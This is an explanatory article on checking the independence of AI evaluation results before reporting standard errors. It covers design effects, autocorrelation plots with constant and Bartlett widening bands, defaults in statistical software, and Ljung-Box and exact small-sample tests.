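# Testing whether successive AI evaluation results are independent before reporting standard errors

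## Why a standard error needs independent results

In an AI evaluation, an AI system attempts a series of tasks and a grader scores each attempt. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks called items. The reported result is usually an average, such as 80% of items correct. Repeating the evaluation would give a slightly different average, and the standard error is the estimated standard deviation of the average over such hypothetical repetitions. The usual formula for the standard error assumes that the results are independent of one another. When results come in an order, an evaluator can check this assumption with the classical tool, an autocorrelation plot, which shows how strongly results a given number of places apart correlate.

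Write the scores, in order, as $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with average $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$. The usual formula is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2 .$$

If every score is 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, the average is simply the share of passes, $\hat p$, and the formula reduces (up to a factor very close to 1) to

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}} .$$

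An interval that reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average should then contain the true value in about 95% of repetitions.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out both formulas for language-model evaluations and recommended printing the standard error beneath each score. At the time, reports of question-and-answer benchmarks seldom had error bars. The pass-or-fail formula is only for pass-or-fail scores. If every item earned half marks, the scores would not vary and $s$ would be 0, but the pass-or-fail formula would still use a variance of 0.25. Miller found that Meta had misapplied the formula in this way when calculating confidence intervals for its Llama 3 models, which made some of the intervals too wide. Dependence between results is more serious because it usually makes intervals too narrow.

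### Independence and the conditions close to it

Results are independent when learning any of them does not change the probabilities of the others, as with repeated tosses of a coin whose bias is known.

Uncorrelated is a weaker condition: it asks only that the covariance of each pair be zero. Toss a fair coin twice and write down a third result, a pass exactly when the two tosses agree. Any two of these three results are uncorrelated, but the first two together settle the third. (For a single pair of pass-or-fail results the two conditions coincide, so an example needs at least three.)

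Results are identically distributed when each, taken alone, has the same probabilities, but they can still depend on each other. If one coin toss is recorded five hundred times, the five hundred results are identically distributed, yet any one of them determines all the others.

A sequence is exchangeable when it has the same joint probabilities in every order. Independent results from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are $n$ tosses of a single coin picked at random from a bag of differently biased coins. Every order of the same heads and tails is equally likely, but the tosses are dependent because a run of early heads makes it more likely that the coin favours heads.

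The International Organization for Standardization's *Evaluation of the uncertainty of measurements from a stationary autocorrelated process* (2022) defines white noise as a series of identically distributed values with no correlation between them, and then treats such a series as independent. But repeating the three-result example with fresh draws each time gives a series that is uncorrelated and not independent. The mistake does little harm to the standard error, because correlation is the only kind of dependence that affects the variance of an average. Full independence matters more when turning the standard error into a 95% interval, because the ordinary form of the central limit theorem assumes it.

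### The variance of an average of correlated results

The variance of an average is the sum of all the covariances between its members, divided by $n^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\operatorname{Cov}(x_i,x_j).$$

Assume that the series is stationary, which in ISO's definition means a constant mean, a constant variance $\sigma^2$, and a correlation between two results that depends only on how far apart they stand. That distance is the lag, $k$, and the correlation at that lag is the autocorrelation, $\rho_k$. The double sum then has $n$ terms in which a result meets itself, each worth $\sigma^2$. At lag $k$ there are $n-k$ pairs, and each appears twice, worth $\sigma^2\rho_k$ each time. Collecting terms gives

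$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[\,1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k\right].$$

If every $\rho_k$ is zero, the bracket equals 1 and the variance of the average is $\sigma^2/n$. The bracket is called the design effect, and it is the true variance of the average divided by the variance it would have if the results were independent. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent results whose average would be equally precise.

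Zięba (2010), in *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*, traces the formula back to a 1935 geophysics paper and lists ten names that different fields gave to the effective sample size, mostly without knowing of each other's work. Meteorologists often needed to calculate it because one day's weather resembles the next.

A simple case is correlation that decays geometrically: $\rho$ at lag 1, $\rho^2$ at lag 2, and so on. For a series much longer than the reach of the correlation, the sum in the bracket comes to $\rho/(1-\rho)$ and the design effect to

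$$1+\frac{2\rho}{1-\rho}=\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Suppose a system gets 80% of 500 items correct and $\rho = 0.2$, for example because it passes 84% of the time after a pass and 64% of the time after a fail. The usual formula gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/500}$, or 1.79 percentage points. The design effect is $1.2/0.8 = 1.5$, so the true standard error is 1.79 times the square root of 1.5, or 2.19 points, and the effective sample size is $500/1.5$, or 333. (Keeping the $k/n$ terms changes the design effect from 1.5 to 1.499.) An evaluator would need 750 such results to bring the true standard error down to 1.79 points.

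Repeating the calculation for other values of $\rho$ shows how quickly the problem grows. The last column uses the 95% interval from the usual formula and assumes that the average is approximately normally distributed.

| Correlation at lag 1 | Design effect | True standard error (points) | Effective sample size | Share of "95%" intervals that contain the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.67 | 1.46 | 750 | 98% |
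| 0 | 1 | 1.79 | 500 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.19 | 333 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.10 | 167 | 74% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 5.37 | 56 | 49% |

Negative autocorrelation instead makes the usual interval too wide. If passes and fails tend to alternate, highs and lows cancel faster than they would by chance, so the effective sample size exceeds the number of results. Zięba gives the extreme example of averaging the differences between successive independent readings. Neighbouring differences have a correlation of −1/2, and the effective sample size is about $n^2$ because everything cancels in the average except the first and last readings. Pass-or-fail results cannot be nearly as negatively correlated when the pass rate is high. At 80% correct, a series whose autocorrelation decays geometrically cannot have a lag-1 correlation below −0.25, because at that value every fail is followed by a pass.

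Autocorrelation also distorts $s$ itself, though usually much less. With 500 results and $\rho = 0.2$, $s^2$ is too small by about a tenth of a percent on average. With 20 results and $\rho = 0.8$, it is too small by nearly a third, which makes the standard error of a very short series even more of an underestimate. All of these corrections also require known values of $\rho_k$, but an evaluator has to estimate them from the data.

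Checking results in order cannot reveal the dependence in the example of the coin drawn from a bag. If half the coins pass 90% of the time and half pass 50%, then over repeated runs of drawing a coin and tossing it, any two tosses in the same run have a correlation of 0.19, however far apart they are. For 500 tosses, the design effect is therefore about 96, and the standard error around the bag's average of 70% is 20 points, where the usual formula would give roughly 2. But the evaluator has only one coin, and its tosses look exactly like independent ones because the coin's bias is absorbed into $\bar x$, leaving no pattern to see in a plot. The usual formula is right if the evaluator wants that coin's bias and wrong if they want the bag's average, and examining the sequence cannot settle which one they want.

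### Three meanings of "order"

The formula needs an order only to group pairs by lag, and evaluation results can have several orders at once.

Clock time is the order in which the system produced its answers. It matters when something about the system changes or fluctuates, such as a silent update or a heavy load on the servers. A lasting change in the success probability is called drift, and it violates the stationarity assumption. Milder fluctuations limit the benefit of frequent testing. Zięba shows that the effective sample size levels off as a fluctuating quantity is read more often within a fixed period. For one set of measurements lasting 286 seconds, with correlations that fade over about a quarter of a second, the ceiling is roughly 600 effective observations. ISO's method covers only series equally spaced in time, and calls to an AI system are often unevenly spaced, so two results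 ten places apart in a log may be separated by ten seconds or by an hour.

Evaluation results can be ordered by their items' positions in the benchmark file, even if the evaluator runs all the items in parallel. Neighbouring items in the file may share a passage, topic or template, but related items can also be far apart. MGSM, a test of grade-school mathematics, has 2,500 items made from 250 problems in ten languages. If a file lists one language after another, versions of the same problem are at least 250 places apart, far beyond the lags that most autocorrelation charts cover.

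Turns within a conversation are different again, because earlier results can cause later ones. The system's first answer becomes part of the input for its second, and a refusal or mistake at turn two is still in the input at turn five.

Rearranging results does not remove the dependence between them. The double sum of covariances runs over every pair, so the variance of the average is the same in any order. Shuffling the 500 results from the worked example after the fact leaves the design effect at 1.5 but spreads the correlation evenly over all lags, at about 0.001 each, which is too small for any chart to show.

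### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

A standard error describes variation over repetitions, so evaluators have to define what counts as a repetition. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that a single accuracy figure can represent. Benchmark accuracy is the system's expected performance on the benchmark's own items, while generalized accuracy is its expected performance on the wider population of similar items that the benchmark represents.

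For benchmark accuracy a repetition would pose the same items again, and only the system's answers could change. For generalized accuracy it would also draw new items. Miller takes the second view and supposes that the items come from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. That is an assumption about what the items represent, and nobody can check it by watching the draw. It does allow a clean division of the variance. Let $x$ now stand for an item's own pass probability, which differs from item to item, and $\sigma_i^2$ for the variance of the answer to item $i$. Then

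$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}.$$

Generalized accuracy has both terms. For benchmark accuracy only the second remains, because the items stay put.

In an example of Miller's, pass probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the first term 1/12 and the second 1/6. More trials per item (a trial is one attempt by the system at one item) shrink the second term and leave the first alone. For a benchmark of 500 items the standard errors, in percentage points, work out as follows:

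| Trials per item | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited | 1.29 | 0 |

With one trial per item, $s/\sqrt n$ gives 2.24, which is correct for generalized accuracy but about 22% too large for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of AI 800-3, describes the same pattern in real data from GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions. The simple formula gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy and needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark itself but not on the population of questions it represents. AI 800-3 also fits mixed models, which gain more precision by making additional assumptions. An evaluator who wants the narrower interval needs at least two trials on some items, because the variation in a model's answers to the same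 item can't be estimated from one answer per item.

Ten trials on each of 500 items give 5,000 results. If an evaluator pools them and applies the usual formula as if they were all independent, the standard error is 0.71 points. That is half the correct figure for generalized accuracy, but still too large for benchmark accuracy. Readers therefore can't judge whether the standard error is too small until the evaluator says which accuracy it describes.

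The standard errors for the two accuracies also require different kinds of independence. For benchmark accuracy, the answers must be independent given the items, which fails if, for example, a server fault spoils fifty answers in a row. Generalized accuracy also requires the items to be drawn independently. Several items about one passage violate this second requirement, even when the system answers each in a fresh session. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which treats the passage as the unit drawn. If a system always gives the same answer to the same item, its benchmark accuracy has no sampling error, and $s/\sqrt n$ measures only the variation due to the choice of items.

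### Randomness as something to check first

Engineers dealt with dependent results long before anyone tested language models. NIST's online handbook of engineering statistics starts from a model in which each measurement is a constant plus an error. Its page *Underlying Assumptions* lists what the model needs: data that behave like random drawings, from a fixed distribution, with fixed location and fixed variation. The chapter containing that page, *Exploratory Data Analysis*, recommends testing all four assumptions routinely and calls randomness "the most critical but the least tested" of them. In NIST's *Case Studies Introduction*, the analyst runs randomness checks to find out whether the standard error $s/\sqrt n$ is valid for the data, and only then relies on it.

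Measurement specialists have the same worry. ISO repeats a warning from the international guide to measurement uncertainty that the usual formula may be inappropriate for observations correlated in time, and attributes the correlation to the measuring system, the process itself, or both. Zhang (2006), in *Calculation of the uncertainty of the mean of autocorrelated measurements*, proposed a replacement formula for stationary series and tested it on weighings and on line widths measured with an electron microscope. Cox and Zhang say the usual formula often gives an "inappropriately low" uncertainty for autocorrelated observations.

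The handbook chapter goes further and states that results from the formula are "of no value unless the randomness assumption holds". That is too strong as a claim about the arithmetic. At $\rho = 0.2$ the formula understates the standard error by 18%, and a reader who knew that could still use the result. But a reader who sees only the score and its standard error can't tell whether the standard error is understated by 18% or by a factor of three, as it is at $\rho = 0.8$.

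The handbook's model also fits a benchmark less well than it fits a laboratory balance. Someone who weighs the same object fifty times measures one constant fifty times. A benchmark almost never repeats an item, so the "error" in each result includes both the item's difficulty and the randomness in the answer. Suppose the benchmark's authors drew their items independently and then sorted the file from easy to hard. Passes would bunch at the start and fails at the end, producing strong positive autocorrelation. But sorting doesn't change an average, so $s/\sqrt n$ would still be correct for generalized accuracy, and an evaluator would be wrong to widen the interval because of the plot.

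## How the autocorrelation plot and its confidence bands work

An autocorrelation plot has limits above and below zero, and an estimated correlation beyond them counts as evidence of dependence. The two common formulas for these limits test different hypotheses, and statistical programs differ in which one they use by default.

### Estimating the correlation at each lag

The estimate at lag $k$ is

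$$r_k=\frac{c_k}{c_0},\qquad c_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-k}(x_i-\bar x)(x_{i+k}-\bar x).$$

We calculate the autocorrelation at lag $k$, written $r_k$, by multiplying the deviations from the average for each pair of results $k$ places apart, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared deviations of all the results. If results $k$ places apart tend to fall on the same side of the average, $r_k$ is positive.

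A series has only $n-k$ pairs at lag $k$, so one alternative to dividing by $n$ is to divide by $n-k$. NIST says that this alternative has less bias, but that the $1/n$ version has other desirable properties and is the usual one in statistics. A series of five trials, PFFFP (P for a pass, F for a fail), illustrates one advantage of dividing by $n$. The only pair at lag 4 is the first and last result. Dividing by $n-k$ gives a correlation of 1.5, which is impossible, while dividing by $n$ gives 0.3. Dividing by $n$ also shrinks estimates towards zero at long lags, by a factor of about $1-k/n$. But the formula for the variance of an average multiplies $\rho_k$ by the same factor, so the shrunken estimate can be used in place of that product.

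The plot shows the lag on the horizontal axis and $r_k$ on the vertical axis, usually as thin bars. Many programs include lag 0, where the bar is always 1. For random data, NIST expects almost all the other bars to stay inside the limits and to show no pattern, such as twenty-five positive bars followed by twenty-five negative ones. With 95% limits, about one bar in twenty falls outside them by chance, so the risk of at least one false alarm grows with the number of lags plotted.

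NIST's handbook also shows a few autocorrelation plots of non-random data. In its example of moderate autocorrelation, the bars start at about 0.75 and shrink gradually. With strong autocorrelation, they start just below 1 and fall almost in a straight line until they turn negative. A repeating cycle produces positive and negative spikes that don't shrink toward zero.

### Twenty trials worked by hand

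Suppose an AI system makes 20 attempts at a task, with these results in order:

PPPP FFF PPP FFFF PPP FFF

Half are passes, so the average is 0.5 and every deviation is either +0.5 or −0.5. A pair of equal results adds 0.25 to the sum of products, and a pair of different results subtracts 0.25. The squared deviations sum to $20\times0.25=5$. The formula therefore reduces to counting:

$$r_k=\frac{\text{pairs that agree}-\text{pairs that differ}}{20}.$$

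There are 19 neighbouring pairs. The result changes five times along the series, so 5 pairs differ and 14 agree, which gives $r_1=9/20=0.45$. Two places apart, 8 pairs agree and 10 differ, so $r_2=-0.10$. Further lags work the same way:

| Lag | Pairs that agree | Pairs that differ | $r_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 15 | −0.65 |
| 4 | 3 | 13 | −0.50 |
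| 5 | 7 | 8 | −0.05 |
| 6 | 11 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 12 | 1 | 0.55 |

The constant band, derived below, is ±0.438 for 20 results. The estimates at lags 1, 3, 4 and 7 are outside it, though lag 1 only just. Each unbroken stretch of passes or fails lasts three or four trials, so results three or four places apart usually differ and results seven places apart nearly always agree.

For a half-passing series, $r_1$ depends only on the number of unbroken stretches. If there are $R$ stretches, the result changes $R-1$ times, so $R-1$ of the neighbouring pairs differ and the other $n-R$ agree:

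$$r_1=\frac{(n-R)-(R-1)}{n}=\frac{n+1-2R}{n}.$$

With 20 trials and 6 stretches this again gives 0.45. One stretch more would give 0.35, and no value in between is possible. The lengths of the stretches make no difference to $r_1$. Eight passes, then F, P, F, P, then eight fails also make 6 stretches and $r_1=0.45$, but there $r_2$ is 0.70 instead of −0.10. The second series looks like a system that broke down halfway, and the first looks like a cycle. (If the pass rate is not one half, $r_1$ also depends on the pass rate and on the first and last results.)

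A bar outside the band is evidence of dependence, but it doesn't show that the usual standard error is too small. The design effect for a long series is roughly $1+2\sum\rho_k$, and adding the bars gives an unreliable estimate of it. For the 20 trials, the estimate is 1.9 after lag 1, 1.7 after lag 2, 0.4 after lag 3 and −0.6 after lag 4, which is impossible because it implies a negative variance. Using all $n-1$ lags doesn't help, because deviations from the average sum to zero, and squaring that sum shows that $1+2\sum r_k$ is exactly zero for any series. The plot is therefore a check for dependence, and correcting the standard error also requires a rule for cutting off or down-weighting the long lags.

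### The constant band

Suppose the results are independent, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. In a long series, $\bar x$ is close to $\mu$, so $c_k$ is nearly an average of the products $(x_i-\mu)(x_{i+k}-\mu)$. The two factors in each product are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, so the product has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2\times\sigma^2=\sigma^4$.

The products are also uncorrelated with one another, even when they share a result. At lag 1, the first two are $(x_1-\mu)(x_2-\mu)$ and $(x_2-\mu)(x_3-\mu)$. Multiply them and take the expected value, and the factor $\mathbb{E}[x_1-\mu]=0$ makes the whole thing zero. The variance of $c_k$ is therefore about $\sigma^4/n$. Since $c_0$ is close to $\sigma^2$, dividing by it leaves

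$$\operatorname{Var}(r_k)\approx\frac{1}{n}.$$

The distribution of the scores has cancelled out, so in a long enough series, a system that passes half the time has the same limits as one that passes 95% of the time. Each product shares a result with at most two others, and a version of the central limit theorem covers sums with such limited overlap, so $r_k$ is also roughly normal. In *Simultaneous Inference Bands for Autocorrelations*, Hassler, Pohle and Zahn (2025) credit Anderson and Walker with showing in 1964 that a finite variance is enough, which scores between 0 and 1 always have.

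Limits at 1.96 standard deviations either side of zero form the constant band:

$$\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt n}.$$

The limits are ±0.438 for 20 results, ±0.196 for 100 and ±0.088 for 500. NIST recommends this band for testing randomness.

The normal approximation is less accurate in short series. Dufour (1998), in *Estimation of the mean and autocorrelations of a stationary process*, gives the exact mean of $r_k$ for independent results as $-(n-k)/(n(n-1))$, which is $-1/n$ at lag 1. For 20 trials, the lag-1 estimates therefore centre on −0.05. The bars are shifted slightly downwards, again because deviations from $\bar x$ must sum to zero. Dufour says that using the exact mean and variance makes the normal approximation much more accurate in small samples, and exact tests avoid the approximation.

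The band also assumes that the results have the same distribution throughout. If independent scores on a continuous scale have the same mean throughout but a variance of 1 in one half of the series and 3 in the other, the average variance is 2, and the derivation would give the products a variance of $2^2=4$. Their actual variance averages $(1^2+3^2)/2=5$, so each bar crosses the limits about 8% of the time instead of 5%. The usual standard error of the average is still correct. Hassler and colleagues give wider bands for a related case, common in financial data, where the series is uncorrelated but its squares are correlated.

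### Bartlett's formula and the widening band

When results are dependent, the products are correlated with one another and $r_k$ no longer has variance $1/n$. The British statistician M. S. Bartlett published the general formula in 1946. For a long series,

$$\operatorname{Var}(r_k)\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{h=1}^{\infty}\left(\rho_{h+k}+\rho_{h-k}-2\rho_h\rho_k\right)^2,$$

where $\rho_0=1$ and $\rho_{-h}=\rho_h$. A year later Quenouille (1947), in *A Large-Sample Test for the Goodness of Fit of Autoregressive Schemes*, already noted that Bartlett's results do not depend on the distribution of the underlying errors.

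The general formula depends on how the series arises. The theorem in Dufour's notes requires each value to be a weighted sum of independent shocks from one distribution. Hassler and colleagues cite later work that relaxes this requirement, but the shocks must still have the same variance whatever came before. Dependent pass-or-fail results often break that condition. In the earlier example, the system passes 84% of the time after a pass and 64% after a fail, so the variance of the next result is 0.134 after a pass and 0.230 after a fail. For such a series, the general formula is only a guide. The constant band is unaffected because it assumes independence.

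Two special cases produce the two bands. If the results are independent, every $\rho$ except $\rho_0$ is zero. The only nonzero term in the sum is then at $h=k$, where $\rho_{h-k}=\rho_0=1$, so the sum is 1 and the variance is $1/n$.

Now suppose instead that dependence exists but ends before lag $k$. Then $\rho_k$ and every $\rho_{h+k}$ are zero, and only the squares of $\rho_{h-k}$ remain. As $h$ increases from 1, $h-k$ passes through every lag from $-(k-1)$ upwards, so the sum includes $\rho_0$ once and each earlier autocorrelation twice:

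$$\operatorname{Var}(r_k)\approx\frac{1}{n}\left(1+2\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\rho_j^2\right).$$

This has the same form as the design effect, for a similar reason. At distant lags, two products that start $j$ places apart have a correlation of $\rho_j^2$, because both pairs of factors are correlated. So $r_k$ is an average of correlated products and has its own design effect. Because the correlations are squared, negative autocorrelation also makes $r_k$ more variable.

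Putting the estimates in place of the true values gives the widening band:

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(1+2\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}r_j^2\right)}.$$

The constant band tests whether the series is independent. The widening band at lag $k$ tests whether dependence stops before that lag, however strong it is at shorter lags. The widening band was originally used to choose a moving average model, in which each value combines a fixed number of recent shocks and correlation ends abruptly after that number of lags.

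The bands always agree at lag 1, where there are no earlier estimates to add. After that they can disagree. Take 100 results with $r_1=0.3$, $r_2=0.2$ and $r_3=0.21$:

| Lag | $r_k$ | Constant band | Widening band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | ±0.196 (outside) | ±0.196 (outside) |
| 2 | 0.20 | ±0.196 (outside) | ±0.213 (inside) |
| 3 | 0.21 | ±0.196 (outside) | ±0.220 (inside) |

The autocorrelation at lag 1 falls outside both bands, so we can reject independence with either one. By the widening band, the data are also compatible with dependence that ends after lag 1, but this doesn't prove that the autocorrelations at lags 2 and 3 are zero. If we count only lag 1, the estimated design effect is 1.6 and the standard error needs to be 26% larger. With all three lags, the design effect is 2.42 and the increase is 56%.

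The choice of band can change the conclusion about independence. If the first two autocorrelation estimates from 100 results were 0.19 and 0.20, the second would fall outside the constant band, but both would fall inside the widening band, which is ±0.203 at the second lag. An evaluator testing independence should use the constant band, because the widening band is never narrower. The widening band grows with the lag even for independent data, because it adds up the squares of estimates that are not exactly zero. With 100 results, it is typically about 16% too wide by lag 20.

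In the 20-trial series, the widening limits are ±0.52 at lag 3, ±0.66 at lag 4 and ±0.77 at lag 7. The autocorrelation at lag 3 is still outside these limits, but those at lags 4 and 7 are now inside. Because the autocorrelations at lags 4 and 7 fall outside the constant band, they are further evidence against independence, but they are weak evidence that dependence extends to lag 7.

Bartlett's formula also gives the covariance between two estimates, which matters when someone looks for patterns in the bars. If the results are independent, the estimates at different lags are nearly uncorrelated. But if the true autocorrelation is 0.5 at lag 1 and halves with each further lag, neighbouring estimates at long lags have a correlation of 0.8, even though the true autocorrelations there are practically zero. The bars then rise and fall in slow waves that can look like a cycle.

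Three other methods for dependent data are also named after Bartlett, but they do not give the limits on an autocorrelation plot. His 1935 correction adjusts the test of a correlation between two different series when each is autocorrelated. The Bartlett weights, $1-k/(L+1)$ up to a chosen lag $L$, reduce the influence of long lags in Newey-West standard errors, which estimate the variance of an average directly. Bartlett's periodogram test, which Stata's *wntestb* traces to his 1955 textbook, splits a series into cycles of different frequencies. White noise contains all frequencies equally, so the running total of their contributions should rise in a straight line. The test statistic described by Newton (1999), in *Tests for White Noise*, measures the largest departure from that line.

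### Which band common software draws

The statistics language R draws the constant band by default. R Documentation's *Plot Autocovariance and Autocorrelation Functions* advises "appropriate caution" because this band assumes an uncorrelated series, and suggests that the widening option may be less misleading. This advice is reasonable for judging how far dependence extends, but not for testing independence. SPSS also assumes independence by default, according to IBM's *ACF*.

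MATLAB's documentation contradicts itself about the default confidence limits. MathWorks' *Autocorrelation and Partial Autocorrelation* gives the widening formula as the default, while MathWorks' *autocorr*, the function's own page, says that the function assumes white noise unless the user specifies a moving average model. The example output on the function's page supports the second account, because the limits for a series of electricity prices are ±0.0532 at every lag. The estimate at lag 1 is 0.554, so the widening formula would have put the limits 27% further out at lag 2.

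The widening band is the default in Stata (*corrgram*) and in the Python statistics library statsmodels. Minitab (*Methods and formulas for Autocorrelation*) and JMP also use standard errors that grow with the lag.

The difference has confused users. In *tsa plot_acf*, nak3... (2017) asked the statsmodels mailing list how to plot the $1.96/\sqrt n$ limits instead of a shaded region that changed with the lag. The person who replied first had to work out where the shaded region came from, then described it as a "sequential confidence interval with changing Null hypothesis" and agreed that a constant option would be useful. Setting `bartlett_confint=False` in statsmodels now gives the constant band.

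Programs can draw different limits even at lag 1 because they use different multipliers. For 20 results, 1.96 standard errors is 0.438, but JMP and MATLAB use 2 standard errors, which gives 0.447. Minitab uses a quantile of the $t$ distribution, which gives 0.468. SigmaZone's *Autocorrelation*, a worked example with twenty temperature readings, has the same lag-1 limit. Statistica has a white-noise option, described in TIBCO's *Time Series Analysis*, that uses a variance of $(n-k)/(n(n+2))$ to account for having fewer pairs at longer lags. Its limit at lag 1 would be 0.407.

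The 20-trial series has $r_1=0.45$, so it fails the check by every one of these limits except the $t$-based one. The case for the $t$ quantile is weak here because it normally allows for having estimated a variance from the data. Under independence, the variance of $r_1$ is approximately $1/n$, or slightly smaller in short series, and does not need to be estimated. An evaluator who reports such a check should give the values of $r_k$ and the formula for the limits, since a finding of "no significant autocorrelation" can depend on the program used.

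### What a flat plot cannot show

Results can be seriously biased even when every bar in the plot is inside the limits. For example, if a faulty prompt template cuts off the last answer option in every item, the system's pass rate might fall from 80% to 60%. The results can still be independent around 60%, and the plot will then be flat. As with the coin drawn from a bag, the plot doesn't show the effect because it uses deviations from $\bar x$, which shifts with the pass rate. Running more trials with the same template would only measure the wrong pass rate more precisely.

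Varying the template makes the error detectable in principle, but the plot is a weak way to detect it. If the first 250 of 500 trials use a sound template and the rest use the faulty one, the correlation at short lags is only about 0.05, well inside the limits of ±0.088. Comparing the two halves directly would show a gap of 20 percentage points, five times its standard error.

Correlation also misses nonlinear dependence. In the earlier example, the first two results are fair coin tosses and the third is a pass exactly when they agree. Repeating this with fresh tosses gives a flat plot, yet the three results in a group are all passes a quarter of the time, against an eighth under independence, and they are never all fails. The standard error is unaffected, but an evaluator who assumed independence when estimating the chance of three successes in a row, for example because an agent must complete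 three steps, would get half the true value.

Finally, a plot can miss correlation because it shows too few lags. By default, SPSS shows 16 lags, MATLAB 20 and Stata at most 40. In a MathWorks example, a simulated series has strong correlations at lags 12, 24 and 36, but MATLAB's default plot leaves out the last two. Hassler and colleagues give R's default as ten times the base-10 logarithm of $n$, rounded down, so for the 2,500 items of MGSM, R would stop at lag 33. If the file is sorted by language, translations of the same problem are 250 or more results apart, and an evaluator would have to request lags 250, 500 and so on. The confidence limits for 2,500 results are ±0.039, so even a modest correlation at those lags would be visible.

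## How the tests perform on short pass-or-fail series

The limits on an autocorrelation plot give a 5% false-alarm rate for one lag of a long series. Evaluators usually look at many lags of a short series, and their scores often take only two values. Exact counts and simulations show how much these differences matter.

### False alarms over many lags

If the results are independent, a plot of 20 lags has on average one bar outside the constant band. The estimates at different lags are nearly independent too, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

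$$1-0.95^{20}=64\%.$$

One remedy is to combine the lags into a single test. Greta Ljung and George Box proposed this statistic for the first $H$ lags in 1978:

$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{H}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}.$$

Under independence, $r_k$ has a variance of roughly $(n-k)/(n(n+2))$, so each term in $Q$ is a squared estimate divided by its approximate variance. $Q$ then approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $H$ degrees of freedom, and a large value is evidence of dependence at some lag. MathWorld's *Ljung-Box Test* notes that analysts usually subtract degrees of freedom when they test the residuals of a fitted time-series model. An evaluator who tests the raw scores has fitted no such model and keeps all $H$.

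The other remedy keeps the plot but widens its limits. Hassler and colleagues give a simultaneous band, which all $H$ bars together stay inside with probability $1-\alpha$ when the results are independent:

$$\pm\frac{z}{\sqrt n},\qquad z=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+(1-\alpha)^{1/H}}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ gives quantiles of the standard normal distribution. For 20 lags and $\alpha=0.05$, $z$ is 3.02 instead of 1.96, so the limits for 500 results move from ±0.088 to ±0.135. The simpler Bonferroni rule, which tests each lag at level $\alpha/H$, also gives 3.02 to two decimals. Romano and Tirlea (2020), in *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series*, recommend Bonferroni because it costs so little and holds even if the estimates depend on one another.

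The 20-trial series from the previous section fails both checks. $Q$ over the first seven lags is 38.1, above the 5% critical value of 14.1. Only the bar at lag 3 (−0.65) is outside the simultaneous limits for seven lags (±0.60), while four bars are outside the constant band.

Hassler and colleagues compared these methods on 1,000 simulated series per setting, with normally distributed values and a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. The table's last two columns give the share of dependent series that each method detected when the correlation was 0.25 at lag 1 and decayed geometrically.

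| Results | Lags tested | False alarms, separate limits | False alarms, simultaneous band | False alarms, Ljung-Box | Caught, simultaneous band | Caught, Ljung-Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 8% | 8% | 9% | 43% | 46% |
| 50 | 10 | 51% | 5% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| 50 | 25 | 68% | 2% | 14% | 9% | 28% |
| 200 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 96% | 96% |
| 200 | 10 | 61% | 8% | 9% | 83% | 75% |
| 200 | 25 | 89% | 7% | 12% | 74% | 60% |

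Both remedies control false alarms far better than separate limits do, but the number of lags tested matters more than which remedy is used. With 200 results, going from one lag to 25 cuts the Ljung-Box test's detection rate from 96% to 60%, because the extra lags add mostly noise. With 50 results and 25 lags, the detection rate is 28%, but this overstates the test's performance because it also rejects 14% of independent series. An evaluator who expects neighbouring results to resemble each other most should decide in advance to test lag 1, or a handful of lags, and treat the rest of the plot as description.

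### Exact moments for short series

As the previous section noted, estimates from short series centre slightly below zero. Dufour and Roy (1985), in *Some Robust Exact Results on Sample Autocorrelations and Tests of Randomness*, show that this needs only exchangeable results, not independent ones. The argument is short. Write $z_i=x_i-\bar x$ for the deviations. They sum to zero, and squaring that sum gives

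$$0=\sum_i z_i^2+\sum_{i\neq j}z_iz_j .$$

There are $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of different results, so the average product over all of them is $-\sum z_i^2/(n(n-1))$. If every order is equally likely, each pair at lag $k$ has this average as its expected product. The estimate $r_k$ adds up $n-k$ such products and divides by $\sum z_i^2$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[r_k]=-\frac{n-k}{n(n-1)} .$$

The scores can have any distribution, provided that they are not all equal. If they are, $r_k$ is zero divided by zero.

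Dufour and Roy also derived exact variances, then simulated 10,000 independent normal series at each of five lengths from 10 to 100. They standardized the estimates in several ways and counted how often a nominal 5% test rejected. For the one-sided test against positive dependence at lag 1, the results were:

| Results | Rejections with mean 0 and variance $1/n$ | Rejections with exact mean and variance |
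|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 4.9% |
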